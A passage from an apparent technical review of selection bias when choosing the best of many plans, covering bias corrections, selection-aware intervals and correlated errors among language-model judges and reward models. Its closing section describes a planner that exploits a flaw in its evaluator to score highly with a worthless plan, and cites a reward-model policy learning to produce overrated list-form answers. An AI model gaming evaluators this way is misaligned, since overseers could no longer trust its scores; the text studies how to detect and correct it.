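The weights in step 3 define a *soft* selection rule, which chooses the candidate to deploy at random, using the weights as probabilities. A hard rule always deploys the candidate with the highest score. The researchers chose a soft rule because hard selection makes the margin of error unreliable when candidates are nearly tied. The leader can then change from one split to the next, and a calculation based on small changes in the scores doesn't account for these jumps. In simulations with two candidates, the 95% intervals contained the rule's true value as little as 89.8% of the time for a hard rule, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for a soft rule.

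Conventional intervals around the winner's own score can fail much more badly. When the researchers simulated 50 equally good candidates and 500 test items, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed lay entirely above it. The intervals were wide enough but centred too high. SIREN's intervals contained the true accuracy 94.4% of the time.

The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, eleven open-weight language models, two search programs and four search budgets. On the mathematics questions with random search, the winner's own score averaged 3.06 percentage points above the reference value. SIREN's estimate was 0.01 points below it, with a typical error of 0.14 points.

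However, the experiments compare the winner's score with the value of SIREN's own soft rule rather than with the best candidate's accuracy, so much of the gap comes from the difference between those two targets. The experiments set τ to 1 and expressed accuracies as fractions, which makes the soft rule's weights almost equal. Suppose one of ten candidates has an accuracy of 32% and the other nine have 20%. The best candidate gets a weight of about 11%, barely more than an equal share of 10%, and the soft rule's value is about 21%. Against that reference, someone who deploys the best candidate and correctly reports its accuracy as 32% would appear to overstate it by 11 points.

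A second analysis addresses this by comparing each method's estimate with the value of the rule that method actually uses. It treats the observed table of results as the truth and draws new test sets from it. Over all 176 combinations of subject, model, search program and budget, the winner's own score had differed from the soft rule's value by 1.85 points on average, but it was only 0.22 points above the value of its own hard rule. SIREN's average absolute error for its own target was 0.24 points, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Selection bias was probably small here because the shortlists had at most ten candidates and the pools had more than 1,000 items.

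Whether a search appears to help can depend on the target being estimated. With the standard instructions, the model Phi-3.5 had a reference accuracy of 19.2% on the mathematics questions. After a random search with the smallest budget, SIREN gave 17.4%, which suggests that the search had lowered accuracy, but the winner scored 23.4%. When the researchers chose a winner on one half of the items and tested it on the other half, it scored 23.3%, so selection alone does not explain the high score. A user who deploys the top candidate can expect an improvement, while one who draws almost at random from the shortlist can expect a loss.

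SIREN's statistical guarantee applies only after the shortlist is frozen. Its margin of error accounts for the random selection of test items for the pool, but not for the possibility that another run of the search would have produced a different shortlist. The pool must also exclude the items that guided the search, because otherwise neither half of the pool would be a held-out test.

To see how much the search itself varies, the researchers reran one search, on the law questions with the model Qwen3-8B, twice on each of five sets of items. The soft rule from one run, fixed in advance, had an accuracy of 34.7% on further items, while the candidates returned by the ten runs averaged 35.2%. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.0 to 1.9 points, too wide to show that the two accuracies agree to within a point.

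Evaluating the whole search requires repeating it. In *nested cross-validation*, researchers divide the items into parts. For each part, they run the complete search on the other items and test the returned candidate on that part. A single estimate of 32.4% used five parts with four runs for each, so it required 20 complete searches.

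## Which correction suits which purpose?

Shrinkage, re-scoring and cross-fitting are all meant to correct the optimistic bias in the estimated value of the plan that a search selects. A decision maker may also want a better plan, an estimate that is usually close to the true value, or an interval that contains the true value as often as its stated confidence level implies. No single correction is best for all of these aims.

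### Three measures of the winner's curse

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities:

- The *selective winner's curse* is the winner's score minus the winner's true value.
- The *global winner's curse* is the winner's score minus the true value of the best plan.
- *Regret* is the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the winner.

It follows that

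selective curse − global curse = regret.

In the running example, the winner scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77, while the best plan is worth 2.51. Subtracting the selective curse of 1.77 from the winner's score gives the winner's value, and subtracting the global curse of 1.04 gives the best plan's value. The two corrections differ by the regret, about 0.73, so neither is right for both purposes. Berman and colleagues recommend the selective measure to people who will adopt one option and stop, and the global measure to people who will keep experimenting.

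Regret depends only on which option is chosen, so holding data back from the choice increases regret. The table shows what the normal model implies for an experiment with two options and 30 participants per option. All figures are in SDs of the participants' outcomes.

| True gap between the options | Selective curse | Global curse | Regret | Regret if half the data make the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
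| 0 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

### Which method did best?

Berman and colleagues compared the main corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, running each setup 20,000 times. One correction, the *bootstrap*, redraws the data many times, picks a winner each time and subtracts the average overstatement. They recommend the following methods.

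| True gap | Least selective bias | Least global bias | Most reliable interval | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Single split | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Raw scores |
| 0.8 | Raw score | Raw score | Conventional | Raw scores |

*Empirical likelihood* intervals contain every value that the data could support after a modest reweighting of the observed outcomes. Berman and colleagues adapted the method to allow more reweighting when the options look tied.

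Their advice on squared error is less clear. For tied options, they recommend shrinkage in their summary table but the bootstrap in their text. At moderate gaps, either shrinkage or the raw score did best, depending on the noise and the number of participants. At large gaps, the raw score did best because there was little bias to remove and every correction added noise.

The choice of method depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.5 and 30 participants per option, the raw score is 0.016 too high for the option selected using the full data. The cross-fitted estimate for that option is 0.030 too low, because selection using only half the data more often results in the worse option. With ten participants per option, the raw score is 0.095 too high and the cross-fitted estimate is 0.041 too low.

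Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments like those on Optimizely, a platform for testing versions of web pages, with 5,700 visitors and two to ten versions. In these simulations, 82% of the versions had no effect, and the best two differed by only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations on average. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became competitive as the number of versions grew. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few versions, and the bootstrap had the smallest with many. Choosing by raw scores gave the lowest regret for every number of versions.

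A low-bias estimate can still have a margin of error that is too small. When two options are tied, the estimates from the two cross-fitting rounds have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. The variance of their average is therefore 32% larger than the usual formula for independent estimates gives, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 91% of the time.

### Intervals that allow for selection

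A conventional 95% interval, which extends 1.96 noise SDs on either side of a score, contains the winner's true value only about 60% of the time in the running example. The problem is worst when the options are equally good. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this case in *Inference conditional on selection*, and conventional 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in 0.85% of datasets. That share rose to 77.9% with medium differences between the options and 88.8% with large ones.

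The simplest remedy is a *Bonferroni correction*, which widens the intervals until they all contain their true values at once with the desired probability. For 100 plans, it extends the 95% interval to 3.48 on either side of the score, so a winner that scored 3.55 gets an interval from 0.07 to 7.03.

This guarantee holds on average over all the options that might win. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one option worth 4 against others worth 0 and constructed 90% Bonferroni intervals. These contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when an option worth 0 won, so they were less reliable for people who had chosen badly. Neufeld and colleagues prefer *conditional* intervals, which have the stated coverage whichever option wins.

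*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) shows how to construct such intervals without a prior. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won. The interval contains the true values for which the observed score would be unsurprising under this distribution. The estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

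Suppose the winner scored 3.55 and the runner-up 3.0, a typical gap in the running example. The conditional estimate is 2.62, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 5.4. If the runner-up had scored 1.0, the estimate would be 3.54, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.5, close to the conventional one. A narrow win makes the interval wide because even a poor plan, if it beat 3.0, would probably have scored about 3.55.

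One fresh score of the frozen winner gives a conventional 95% interval 3.9 wide, while the conditional interval after the narrow win is 8.7 wide. If the prior is right, the Bayesian interval is narrower still, at 2.8 wide (0.4 to 3.2).

Andrews and colleagues usually recommend a *hybrid* interval. They first construct a very wide interval that is almost certain to cover every option's true value, then apply the conditional method within those limits. This keeps the final interval from becoming extremely wide, but the stated coverage holds only on average over the possible winners. For 50 American metropolitan areas, they estimated how much children's income rank in adulthood differs between the most promising neighbourhoods and those where families with housing vouchers typically live.

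| Method | Average estimated gain (percentile points) | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

In simulations based on the same data, empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. They did worse on average where the normal prior fitted badly.

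A corrected interval can also show that selection alone does not explain a disappointing result. The JOBSTART experiment tested job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. A centre in San Jose raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but researchers who tried the same approach at 12 other sites measured a loss of $1,135. Simulations based on the original experiment showed that the conventional estimate for the winning site would be too high about 85% of the time. But San Jose had won so clearly that the conditional and hybrid methods hardly changed its result. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failed replication.

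These methods require the joint distribution of the errors, which is hard to know when every candidate answers the same test items. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives an interval that allows any dependence between the errors, provided that the analyst can bound each one separately. It works like a Bonferroni correction that mostly ignores plans too far behind to have realistically won. If only ten of 100 plans are competitive, the 95% interval extends about 2.81 on either side instead of 3.48. In the running example, the scores are too close together for this to help, and the lower limit stays at 0.07.

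Zrnic and Fithian's method also produces a list of candidates that contains the truly best one with a stated probability. A decision maker can use this list to choose which plans to test again. Zrnic and Fithian applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on language models' answers. At the 90% level, their list of models that could have the highest win rate contained six models, compared with nine under a standard correction.

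### Calculating the bias from the optimisation itself

The intervals above apply to a list of separate plans. In other problems the plan is a set of adjustable numbers, such as the fraction of a portfolio held in each asset, which a program tunes to minimise the average loss on past data. The tuned plan's loss on those data is, on average, lower than its expected loss on new data, just as a winner's score is too high on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula that estimates and removes this bias. The formula generalises the Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for comparing statistical models on the data used to fit them.

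For example, suppose the plan is a single number x, and its loss is the squared distance between x and an outcome with variance 1. Setting x to the mean of 100 past outcomes minimises the average loss on them. That loss averages 0.99 on the past outcomes but 1.01 on new ones, because each past outcome pulled x slightly toward itself and so lowered its own loss. The criterion multiplies each data point's influence on the plan by the sensitivity of that point's loss to the plan, and combines the products into a correction. Here the correction is about 0.02, which makes up the difference between the two averages.

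Cross-validation can correct the same bias, but it has to repeat the optimisation. Leaving out one data point at a time requires as many extra optimisations as there are points. Splitting the data into five parts requires only five, but each uses less data and tends to produce a worse plan. The criterion requires only the original optimisation. Iyengar and colleagues tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 data points, using it to choose how strongly to guard against errors in the data. The uncorrected average underestimated the cost, and five-part cross-validation overestimated it. The criterion's estimate was close enough to the true cost to identify the best setting.

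To use the formula, the analyst has to know the cost function and how the plan responds to the data, so it can't be used with an evaluator that returns only a score. The formula also relies on small changes in the data causing small changes in the plan. This can fail when the plan is a choice among separate answers, because a small change in the data can switch the choice from one answer to another.

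### Combining shrinkage with a held-out score

A decision maker who has both a prior and a held-out score can use both. In the running example, the first score of 3.55 leaves the winner's true value with a posterior mean of 1.77 and a variance of 0.5. This posterior becomes the prior for the held-out score F, whose independent error has a variance of 1. The weight on the new score is

0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3,

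so the combined estimate is

2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 × F.

The remaining variance is 1/(1/0.5 + 1/1) = 1/3, which gives an SD of 0.58. A fresh score of 3.0 gives a combined estimate of 2.18, and a fresh score of 0.5 gives 1.35.

Adding the two scores and dividing by three gives the same result, because the prior mean of 0 counts as much as one score. With k fresh scores, their average has a weight of k/(k + 2) and the remaining variance is 1/(k + 2).

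| Fresh scores | Weight on their average | SD of the combined estimate | SD of the fresh average alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | – |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The prior is therefore most useful when fresh scores are scarce, but it also helps when the decision maker re-tests several finalists. In the earlier example with ten finalists, the highest fresh score was, on average, 1.89 above the group's mean, but the new winner was only 0.63 better than the group. The combined estimate counts one third of the 1.89 lead, which matches the winner's actual advantage of 0.63. So with a correct prior, the decision maker can use the same fresh scores to choose a finalist and to value it, without a further test.

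Errors in the assumed prior or noise level can also bias the combined estimate. If an analyst assumes a noise SD of 1 when it is really 2, the estimate averages 2.24 for a winner worth 1.12. A decision maker who doubts the prior can report the fresh score alone and accept the extra noise.

### The three remedies compared

| | Shrinkage | Held-out re-scoring | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A prior, or enough scores to estimate one, and the size of the evaluator's whole error | At least one new score of the frozen winner | At least two scores of every plan, or test items that can be split |
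| Costs | No new scores, but work on the prior and noise model | New evaluations, and a noisy figure if there are only a few | Repeated scoring of every plan, and a noisier estimate than the winner's own average |
| Assumes | The prior and noise model are right, and the calculation includes everything that influenced the choice | The new error averages zero given the choice, and no information about it reached the search | The scores used to choose and to evaluate have independent errors, and the plans were fixed before scoring |
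| Leaves uncorrected | Mistakes in the prior or noise model | A poor choice of plan, and errors that the old and new evaluators share | Systematic error, and the gap between choosing with some of the scores and with all of them |

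## How independent are two evaluators' errors?

Once the choice of plan is fixed, re-scoring it with a held-out evaluator still leaves some bias if that evaluator tends to overrate the same plans as the one that selected it. The amount of bias left depends on how strongly their errors correlate.

### How much bias survives re-scoring

Let ε₁ be the selecting evaluator's error on a plan and ε₂ the held-out evaluator's error on the same plan. Their SDs are e₁ and e₂, and their correlation is r. Suppose that both errors are normal and independent of the true values, and that the errors on one plan are independent of those on another. The second error then splits into a part that follows the first error and a remainder u:

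ε₂ = b × ε₁ + u, with b = r × e₂ / e₁.

The remainder is independent of ε₁, and therefore of everything the search used to pick the winner, so it averages zero for the winner. This leaves

E[ε₂ for the winner] = b × E[ε₁ for the winner].

If the two evaluators are equally noisy, b equals r, and a share r of the original bias remains. In the running example with 100 plans, the winner's first score is too high by 1.77 on average.

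| Correlation r | Average held-out score | Remaining overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 3.19 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Adding more held-out evaluators does not reduce the bias if their errors are all equally correlated with the first evaluator's. Averaging a hundred of them with r = 0.5 gives a more precise estimate, but it is still centred on 2.66.

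The remaining bias also depends on the evaluators' noise levels. If the held-out evaluator's error SD is 2 instead of 1, a correlation of 0.5 gives b = 1, and all of the bias remains. If its SD is 0.5, a quarter remains.

A small drop on re-scoring may mean that the search produced little bias, or that the second evaluator repeats the first one's mistakes. The drop averages (1 − b) times the original bias, so with equal noise the average drop is 0.89 when r is 0.5 and only 0.18 when r is 0.9. If b is known, dividing the average drop over many searches by 1 − b recovers the full bias.

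When errors are not normal, the share of a plan's expected overstatement that survives re-scoring can depend heavily on its original score, which a single correlation doesn't show. Take the earlier example in which 1% of scores are faulty and have an error SD of 10. Suppose a second evaluator makes the same error on the faulty plans but an independent error on all others. The overall correlation between the two evaluators' errors is then 0.50. Less than 1% of the expected overstatement survives for a plan that scored 2, because that score is probably not faulty, but practically all of it survives for a plan that scored 8.

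### Repeated scores from one evaluator

When the same evaluator scores a plan twice, both scores contain the same systematic error but different sampling noise. The correlation between their errors, r, is therefore the systematic share of the error variance. If half the error variance is systematic, r is 0.5, and an overstatement of 0.89 remains however many times the evaluator rescores the plan, as in the first section.

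*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model judges. The effects of repeated runs and of rewording the prompt average out within one evaluation design, but the effects of the chosen model and scoring method shrink only if the analyst averages over several designs.

Adding test items has the same limit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine model judges gave to the answers of several dozen AI systems. Some of the variation came from particular judges favouring particular systems. This favouritism adds σ²/n_j to the error variance of a system's average score, where σ² is the variance of the favouritism and n_j is the number of judges, however many items the judges score. With a single judge and unlimited items, two systems would still have to differ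 by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a five-point scale for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

The favouritism almost disappeared when judges compared two answers directly instead of grading each one. But Anand's method measures only disagreement between judges, so it cannot detect a preference that all nine share.

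Repeating a request to a judge may return a stored copy of the first score instead of a new one. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the judges initially did this for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who took the copies for new scores would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### The dependent-score test

Shah and Li simulated how a persistent error affects cross-fitting. Each plan had eight scores, and each score combined the plan's true value, an error common to all eight, and fresh noise. The correlation between the errors of any two scores was ρ. Shah and Li used seven scores to select the best of four plans and the eighth to estimate its value, then rotated the scores. The error SD was 0.4, and the true values lay between 0 and 1. They averaged the results over 40,000 pools of 16 plans.

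| ρ | Overstatement of the chosen plans | Change in the chosen plans' true value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | −0.016 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.183 | −0.048 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.307 | −0.072 | 0.236 |

The third column shows the loss from choosing worse plans than the rule would with independent scores, which happens because the persistent error does not average out over the seven selection scores. The total compares the estimate with the value of a rule that has independent scores, so this loss cancels part of the bias. For a decision maker who adopts the chosen plan, the second column is the relevant one, because it gives the amount by which the estimate overstates that plan's value.

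Even a correlation of 0.1 does considerable damage. Shah and Li's formula for the share of the selection error that reappears in the held-out score, when J scores made the choice, is

Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With seven scores, this share is 44% for ρ = 0.1, 82% for ρ = 0.4 and 97% for ρ = 0.8. Averaging seven scores removes most of the independent noise from the leader's score, so a large part of the remaining error is persistent error, which the eighth score repeats.

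### Reward models with different seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true values, drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and used an ensemble of small reward models to pick the best. When 25% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, choosing by the ensemble's average score eventually led to worse answers as more were drawn. Choosing by the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalising disagreement among its members, prevented this.

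In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained language models from scratch with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preference data, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. All were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

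One reward model then picked the best of 64 summaries, and the others scored its choice. The last column of the table treats the score from models with a different pretraining seed as the true value, so the selecting model's excess over that score is its overestimate. The column gives the share of this overestimate that remains when a model that differs from the selecting model only in its fine-tuning seed re-scores the summary.

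| Model size (parameters) | Selecting model | Different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |

So a new fine-tuning seed removed less than half of the visible inflation. The true surviving share is probably higher, because the models with different pretraining seeds learned from the same preference data and likely share some of the selecting model's errors.

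Ensembles worked better when their members varied more. For the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues used a bigger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with unselected ones. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. But the members also shared some errors. For example, they overrated answers in list form, and a planner trained against them learned to produce such answers.

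### How alike are language models' errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often picked the same wrong option.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
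| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. A model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's, and the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

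Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

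similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Errors also became more alike as models became more capable.

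Since then, several studies have measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. Across three datasets of 1,000 questions, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.33 to 0.39. In the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature barely changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

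Kohli converts such correlations into a number of *effective votes*. If n judges have equally noisy errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is as large as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 amount to 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with that correlation could exceed 1/0.39, or 2.6. On the same three datasets, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

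Such a panel picks better plans than one judge does, but having another similar judge re-score the winner removes little of the panel's bias. Suppose nine judges with error SDs of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.39 score the 100 plans of the running example, and the plan with the highest average score wins. The winner is worth 2.08, compared with 1.77 for a single judge's pick, and the panel overrates it by 0.95. A tenth judge with the same correlation to the others still overrates it by 0.81, or 85% of the panel's bias.

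More recent and more accurate judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better, using pairs with known labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of about 8%. The next table covers these three judges, three Gemini models and five small open-weight models.

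| Pair of judges | Correlation on RewardBench | Correlation on safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Two frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two small open models | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| One frontier and one small open model | 0.07 | 0.17 |

These correlations are only a guide to the r in the surviving-bias formula, because they describe right-or-wrong verdicts on many separate questions, while r describes scores of plans that compete in the same search.

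### What makes errors less alike

Using judges from different model families reduces the correlation between their errors in some studies but hardly at all in others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, the mean error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's main dataset, the gap was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Changing only the random seed may help even less. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and the judges' errors still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

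Even a different kind of judge may repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", specialised systems for scoring work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and their errors were correlated with the other's on most tasks.

Pairing a strong judge with a much weaker one gave the lowest correlations in the table above, but the weaker judge's larger errors offset some of this advantage. On RewardBench, the frontier judges were wrong on 11% of pairs and the small open ones on 34%, which gives error SDs of 0.31 and 0.47. If a frontier judge selects and an open one re-scores, b is 0.07 × 0.47/0.31, or about 0.11. For two frontier judges from different companies, b is about 0.42. By this rough measure, re-scoring with the weak judge leaves about a quarter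 as much bias, but its verdict is noisier.

A panel can also gain from weaker members. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, while the judges they replaced ranked between 1st and 6th. The panel's errors became 25% to 56% more diverse by the paper's measure, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues compared many panels, so the optimiser's curse may account for part of the accuracy gain.

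A human checker probably shares fewer errors with a model judge than another model does. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per question are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the estimate for the nine models. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make does not count as an error. Kohli also drew the ten labels separately for each question from the 100 available, so the estimate leaves out habits that individual annotators carry from one question to the next.

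Measured outcomes avoid this circularity. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers, and their ratings were often higher for teachers whose pupils had gained less. Combining models made the mismatch with learning worse, even when only unanimous verdicts counted. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in the mismatch. A school that selected lessons with one of these models and checked the choice with another would probably have received confident but mistaken confirmation. Test results are a noisy measure of teaching, but their errors have different causes from the errors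 a model makes when rating a transcript.

### Estimating the correlation

Where true values are available for some plans, an analyst can estimate the surviving share directly:

1. Have both evaluators score the same sample of plans.
2. Subtract the true value from each score to get the two errors.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the held-out evaluator's error from the selecting evaluator's error. Its slope estimates b.

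The slope is more useful than the correlation because it allows for unequal noise. With 100 plans, equal noise and a true correlation of 0.5, the slope's standard error is about 0.09, so the surviving bias in the running example could plausibly lie between 0.6 and 1.2.

The sample should resemble the plans that compete in a search. If both evaluators are lenient on one task and strict on another, their errors correlate across tasks, but this doesn't affect which plan wins within a task. The analyst can remove this part of the correlation by scoring several plans per task and subtracting each evaluator's average error on that task. Hossain and colleagues made a related adjustment for question difficulty. The mean correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench stayed at 0.47 when they measured difficulty by the small open models' errors, but fell to 0.28 when they used the other frontier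 judges' errors.

Errors in the reference values also distort the estimated correlation. If the reference value for a plan is too low, both evaluators appear to overrate it, which makes their errors look more alike. With two independent evaluators whose error SDs are 1, reference values with an error SD of 0.5 would produce an apparent correlation of 0.2. Hossain and colleagues tested their own estimate by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and it rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. If the labels come from a model similar to the judges, the estimate is instead too low, because errors that the judges share with the labels aren't counted as errors. Kohli therefore avoided a newer version of RewardBench in which other language models had supplied some of the labels.

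Past winners are especially informative because their errors are large. Once their true values are known, an analyst can divide the held-out evaluator's average overstatement by the selecting evaluator's. In the running example with r = 0.5, fifty winners give this ratio a standard error of about 0.07, which is smaller than a hundred ordinary plans would give. The ratio also reflects errors that the two evaluators share only on extreme plans, as in the example with faulty scores, if such plans have won often enough to appear in the record.

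## Why do the corrections assume a search that does not adapt to the evaluator?

The corrections treat the evaluator's error on a new plan as random. An adaptive planner, whose proposals depend on past scores or on a model of the evaluator, can partly control that error through the plans it proposes. A surviving share estimated from past winners therefore applies to the next winner only if the planner keeps searching in the same way. The same condition applies to a prior, a noise level and a held-out test.

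### The assumption behind each remedy

H is all the information the planner has when it proposes a plan, including earlier plans, their scores and anything it has inferred about the evaluator.

- Shrinkage is safe if, whatever H contains, the new plan's true value and error still follow the prior and noise model that the analyst calibrated.
- Held-out re-scoring requires only that the new error average zero given H and the plan's true value.
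- Cross-fitting requires the same of each part of the scores when that part does the evaluating. Shah and Li note that neither an observed correlation nor a single table of scores can show how much bias results if this condition fails.

These conditions restrict what the planner knows about the errors, so a search can react to scores without violating them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the winner's expected overstatement in a search over K plans is at most e√(2 ln K) if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with SD e. The limit also holds for an adaptive planner, provided that each new error meets the same conditions given the whole history of the search. For example, if a planner stops proposing long answers after several score badly, the limit still holds as long as the errors on its next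 answers are fresh draws. Afrin and Shihab add that the result does not cover training in which the planner and its evaluator keep changing in response to each other, because the condition can then fail.

### A plan built to score 6

In the running example, true values and errors both have an SD of 1, and the analyst halves every score. Suppose a planner has found a flaw in the evaluator and uses it to build a plan that is worth 0 but has an error of 6. The plan scores 6, and shrinkage reduces this to 3, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.4. An error this large would occur by chance in about one plan in a billion, but the adaptive planner can produce it with the first plan it proposes.

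The top score in an ordinary search over 100 plans reaches 6 only about once in 900 searches, so a score of 6 might look suspicious. The planner can avoid this by settling for an error of 3.55, which gives the plan the same score as the average winner of an ordinary search. Shrinkage then reduces that score to 1.77, although the plan is still worth 0.

A Bayesian who knows how the planner works should discount the score. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the observed score for each possible true value. If the planner can reach the same score whatever the plan is worth, this probability is the same for every true value and cancels out. The posterior then equals the prior, so the Bayesian should expect the prior mean of 0 whether the plan scores 3 or 30. The estimate should be even lower if exploiting the evaluator's error makes the plan worse.

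The decision maker usually does not know which kind of planner produced a winner. Suppose some winners come from honest searches over 100 plans, and the rest come from a planner that engineers scores around 6, with an SD of 1, for plans worth 0 on average. The results below are for a winner that scores 6.

| Share of winners with engineered scores | Chance that this score is engineered | Expected true value |
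|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 54% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

With a share of 1%, a winner that scores 3.55 is still worth about 1.77 on average, more than one that scores 6. The earlier example with faulty scores showed the same reversal, but faulty scores do not change in response to the correction. A planner that learns of this discount can aim for 3.55 instead, and the decision maker then has to revise the model again. Demski argues for randomisation in adversarial cases like this.

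Scoring the plan again with the original evaluator would not expose it. A planner cannot predict sampling noise, so any error it exploits must be systematic and would recur. A held-out evaluator with an independent error would give the plan a score of 0 on average.

### How an adaptive planner breaks the assumption

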